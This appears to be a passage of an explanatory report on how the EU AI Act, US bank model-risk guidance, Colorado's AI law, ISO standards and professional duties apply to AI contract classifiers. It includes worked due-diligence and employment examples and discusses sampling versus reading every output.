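The High Court was stricter about legal research in *Ayinde v Haringey* (June 2025), which concerned court documents that cited invented cases. It held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The ruling does not easily carry over to contract classification, because a lawyer can look up every case in a court document, but checking every "no clause" result in the company's portfolio would mean reading 9,360 contracts.

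### When the EU AI Act treats contract review as high-risk

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Stand-alone software such as a contract classifier is high-risk only if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III, and private contract review is not listed. The most detailed guide to the list is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May. The draft is not binding, and the final text may differ.

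Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, so an inaccurate classifier for supplier contracts is not high-risk just because its errors are expensive. The list of high-risk uses also excludes lawyers' use of a classifier to prepare a lawsuit. The European Commission reasons that parties and their lawyers do not act on behalf of a court.

A system is high-risk, however, if its purpose is to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. This includes work by a court-appointed expert, but not by an expert hired by one of the parties. Similar rules cover arbitration and other ways of settling disputes out of court. The Commission excludes tools that only organise or search documents, and includes those that assign a meaning, resolve an ambiguity or draw a legal conclusion.

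A clause classifier could fall on both sides of that line in a single run. A court that uses it to find every passage containing the word "exclusive" is searching. If the classifier labels a promise to buy 90% of one's supplies as exclusivity, it has resolved an ambiguity, and the court is probably using a high-risk system.

The third relevant use is employment. Annex III covers systems used to recruit workers, to monitor or evaluate them, and to make decisions on the terms of a working relationship, promotion or termination. A use is still covered if a person formally makes the decision but relies significantly on the system's output. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, makes the same point to employers.

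Some systems with a listed use are exempt because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. An example is court software that sorts incoming claims into contract and inheritance cases. The software loses the exemption if it also recommends whether a claim is admissible on more than technical grounds. No system is exempt if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance, health or reliability.

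The Commission reads the exemption narrowly. It considers that a tool does more than a narrow procedural task if it scores or ranks material, or labels it as more or less useful for the person deciding. A system in a listed use could therefore lose its exemption if it routes documents by confidence score, because the routing determines which documents a person reads.

Adding a human reviewer does not make a high-risk system exempt either. A provider that relies on the exemption must itself assess whether the system qualifies and register it in an EU database. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, registration is still mandatory after this year's amendments, but requires less information.

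### Logs, oversight, accuracy and monitoring under the Act

The Act divides the duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts its own name on it. The deployer uses the system at work. A company that builds a classifier for its own use can be both.

| Article | Who | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Make the system able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace risks and monitor its operation |
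| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
| 15 | Provider | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and state the accuracy levels and measures in the instructions |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
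| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan |

Under Article 15, what counts as "appropriate" accuracy depends on the circumstances. A provider could therefore state only overall accuracy, which is a poor guide when clauses are rare. A buyer should ask for recall and the false-flag rate for each category.

Contract disputes can start years later, so the company has a reason to keep its logs for longer than six months. If the logs contain personal data, data protection law limits how long it can keep them.

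A provider that relied only on its customers' corrections would learn of few misses, so its monitoring plan under Article 72 should include a random sample of unflagged contracts. Steptoe reports that the Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for these plans, but must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

None of these five articles yet applies to contract classifiers. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems, including those for employment, from 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028,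 as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt, generally until their design changes significantly. An employer that installs a classifier in early 2027 might therefore not have to meet these duties until it replaces the model.

Every provider and deployer must already take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, whatever the risk. The European Parliament and Council softened this duty in July because requiring everyone to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge had proved a burden, especially for small firms.

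### The Act's answer to automation bias

Article 14 names automation bias and requires the provider to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to remain aware that they may rely too much on its output. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this approach because awareness is hard to enforce and many causes of the bias lie outside the provider's control. For example, a provider cannot stop an employer from giving a reviewer 200 contracts a day. Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether the law should address the risk of bias directly, and propose that technical standards refer to the research on it.

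Article 26 addresses part of the criticism by obliging the deployer to give reviewers authority and support. An employer that set deadlines like those at the Department of Veterans Affairs would struggle to show that it had done so. But Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors the reviewers catch. A company could train every lawyer on automation bias and still have reviewers who find only 60% of the clauses the classifier missed. Planting errors for the reviewers to find would reveal this problem.

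### Model-risk guidance for US banks

US banks followed SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on managing the risk of errors in models, for 15 years until the three federal bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

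The guidance covers complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A trained classifier that gives each contract a probability appears to fit that definition. Generative AI is outside the scope because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank replaces its trained classifier with a prompted language model, the guidance therefore no longer covers the tool, even if the new one classifies the same contracts and makes the same mistakes. The Federal Reserve still expects the bank to use its own risk management to determine what controls such a tool needs.

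For models within the scope, the guidance describes these practices:

- Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank pays more attention to the model's limits and may restrict its use or monitor it more closely.
- Experts who are independent enough to be objective, and influential enough to get changes made, challenge the model critically.
- The bank compares the model's outputs with real outcomes, and checks whether changes in products, clients or data have affected its performance.
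- The bank also validates and monitors models that it buys, even if the vendor keeps the code and training data secret.

Comparing outputs with outcomes is harder for contracts than for loans. A bank eventually learns which borrowers failed to repay, but it can learn how many clauses its classifier missed only by having a lawyer read a sample of the unflagged contracts.

How much work a model requires depends on its importance. A classifier that identifies termination rights needs thorough validation if the bank uses the results to calculate its losses in a crisis. For a classifier that files office leases, the bank may only need to keep it on its list of models and watch for changes in how it is used.

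### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered legal services, among other areas, but Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that it will never take effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, weeks before the Act was due to start. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

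Colorado's rewritten AI law seems to have dropped legal services. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists education, jobs, housing, health care, insurance, lending and other financial services, and essential services that the government provides. The list gives examples, so a firm that uses AI to decide which individuals to take on as clients should check the statute's definition. Both versions of the law concern important decisions about individual consumers, so they are a poor fit for reviewing supplier contracts for a corporate buyer.

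Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law still covers employment, so an employer there has to look at how its contract classifier affects decisions about workers. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the new law as centred on transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review.

### What the ISO standards specify

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires the organisation to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. The standard's list of controls includes testing, monitoring in operation and event logs. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. Certification is evidence that a vendor has a process for managing its classifier, but the classifier could still have only 60% recall.

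ISO/IEC TS 4213 specifies ways to measure and compare the performance of machine-learning classifiers, including cases where an item can have several labels, as a contract clause often does. It covers counts of true and false positives and negatives, precision, recall and F1, as well as statistical tests such as McNemar's. A buyer can ask a vendor to report its results using these measures, but will still have to set its own pass mark. ISO has also been working on a successor that covers other tasks, such as recommendation.

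Following either standard doesn't by itself establish compliance with the EU AI Act. The Act presumes compliance only for systems that meet European standards adopted for that purpose and listed in the EU's Official Journal.

### A law firm's due diligence

Suppose a law firm with offices in New York and London reviews the 10,000 contracts for a buyer. Its main duties come from its professional rules. The EU AI Act does not treat this use as high-risk. If the Act applies to the firm, for example because it also has an office in the EU, the firm has to support its staff's knowledge of AI.

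Before uploading the contracts, the firm checks whether the tool learns from them and whether the confidentiality agreement with the seller allows the upload, because the buyer's consent cannot override the seller's rights. The firm then tests the tool on a random sample from the data room, running the exact version it will use for the review, and keeps the results.

The firm's lawyers read the 640 flagged contracts and a random 1,000 of the others. The report to the buyer should state that nobody read the remaining 8,360. If the sample result matches the release test, the report should also state that the classifier probably found between 80% and 97% of the exclusivity clauses. The buyer can then pay for more reading, ask the seller for a contractual promise that no other exclusivity clauses exist, or accept the risk. If a missed clause later leads to a negligence claim, a court will ask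 whether the firm took reasonable care. The firm's defence would be stronger if it had recorded the test and told the client about the review's limits, but it could still lose.

The firm could still end up with a high-risk system by accident, for example by feeding its review logs into an AI tool that scores associates on speed and accuracy. The Commission's examples of high-risk employment uses include a law firm's tool that allocates work according to associates' response times. The scoring tool would probably be on the high-risk list too, even though the contract classifier would not.

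### An employer's employment contracts

Suppose the company also has 2,000 employment contracts in the EU. Whether sorting them is a high-risk use depends on what the company does with the results. The table applies the Commission's draft to five possible uses.

| Use | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| File contracts by type or language | Not high-risk | At most a narrow procedural task |
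| Remind a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to end | Not high-risk | The end date follows from the contract, and the tool suggests no decision |
| Tell the personnel department whether a worker's contract grants extra leave | High-risk if staff largely rely on the answer to refuse leave | Leave is one of the terms of the working relationship |
| Rank workers by how cheaply the company could dismiss them | High-risk | The ranking influences terminations |
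| Recommend whose contract to renew, using attendance records | High-risk, with no exemption | The tool profiles workers |

The second use, which is the Commission's example, becomes high-risk if the tool starts to recommend which contracts should lapse, because the draft treats an AI-driven decision not to renew as a termination. The company also can't avoid the rules by dividing the work between two tools. If the classifier extracts notice periods and a second program uses them to rank workers for dismissal, the Commission would assess the two as one system.

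From December 2027, a company with a high-risk use must keep the logs, monitor the system and assign trained reviewers who can overrule it. It must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work. A company that buys a general contract tool and uses it to choose whom to dismiss may also take on the provider's duties, including those on accuracy and design. Data protection law already applies to all five uses, and it restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person.

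### Whether a person must read every output

Some lawyers and clients think a person should read everything the software produces. Only a lawyer can be held responsible for the advice, and a client who pays for legal review may reasonably assume a lawyer has read the contracts. The *Ayinde* ruling shows what can happen when lawyers trust output they could have checked. Software can also repeat one mistake across a whole portfolio, while lawyers' mistakes are less systematic.

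Opinion 512 accepts sampling in principle, and courts have accepted something similar in litigation. A federal court in New York approved computer-assisted document review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), and the English High Court did so in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016), although both methods left many documents unread. The analogy to due diligence is imperfect because an opponent in litigation can challenge the search, whereas a buyer usually has only its own lawyers to rely on. Reading every document does not guarantee accuracy either. In the company's example, it took 2,390 hours and still left 20 misses.

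Part of the dispute is about what counts as an output. Checking every flag is quick, so there is little reason to skip it. A "no clause" result has no text to check, so a lawyer can verify it only by reading the contract, which is the work the classifier was meant to save. For large portfolios, a lawyer who reads all the flags and a properly sized random sample of the rest has a better defence than one who clicks through 9,360 "no clause" results without opening the files.

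Sampling is much harder to defend when the decision concerns one person, because a classifier with 90% recall across 2,000 employment contracts may still have missed that worker's right to a longer notice period. Before the company dismisses someone, a lawyer should read that person's whole contract, whatever the classifier reported.
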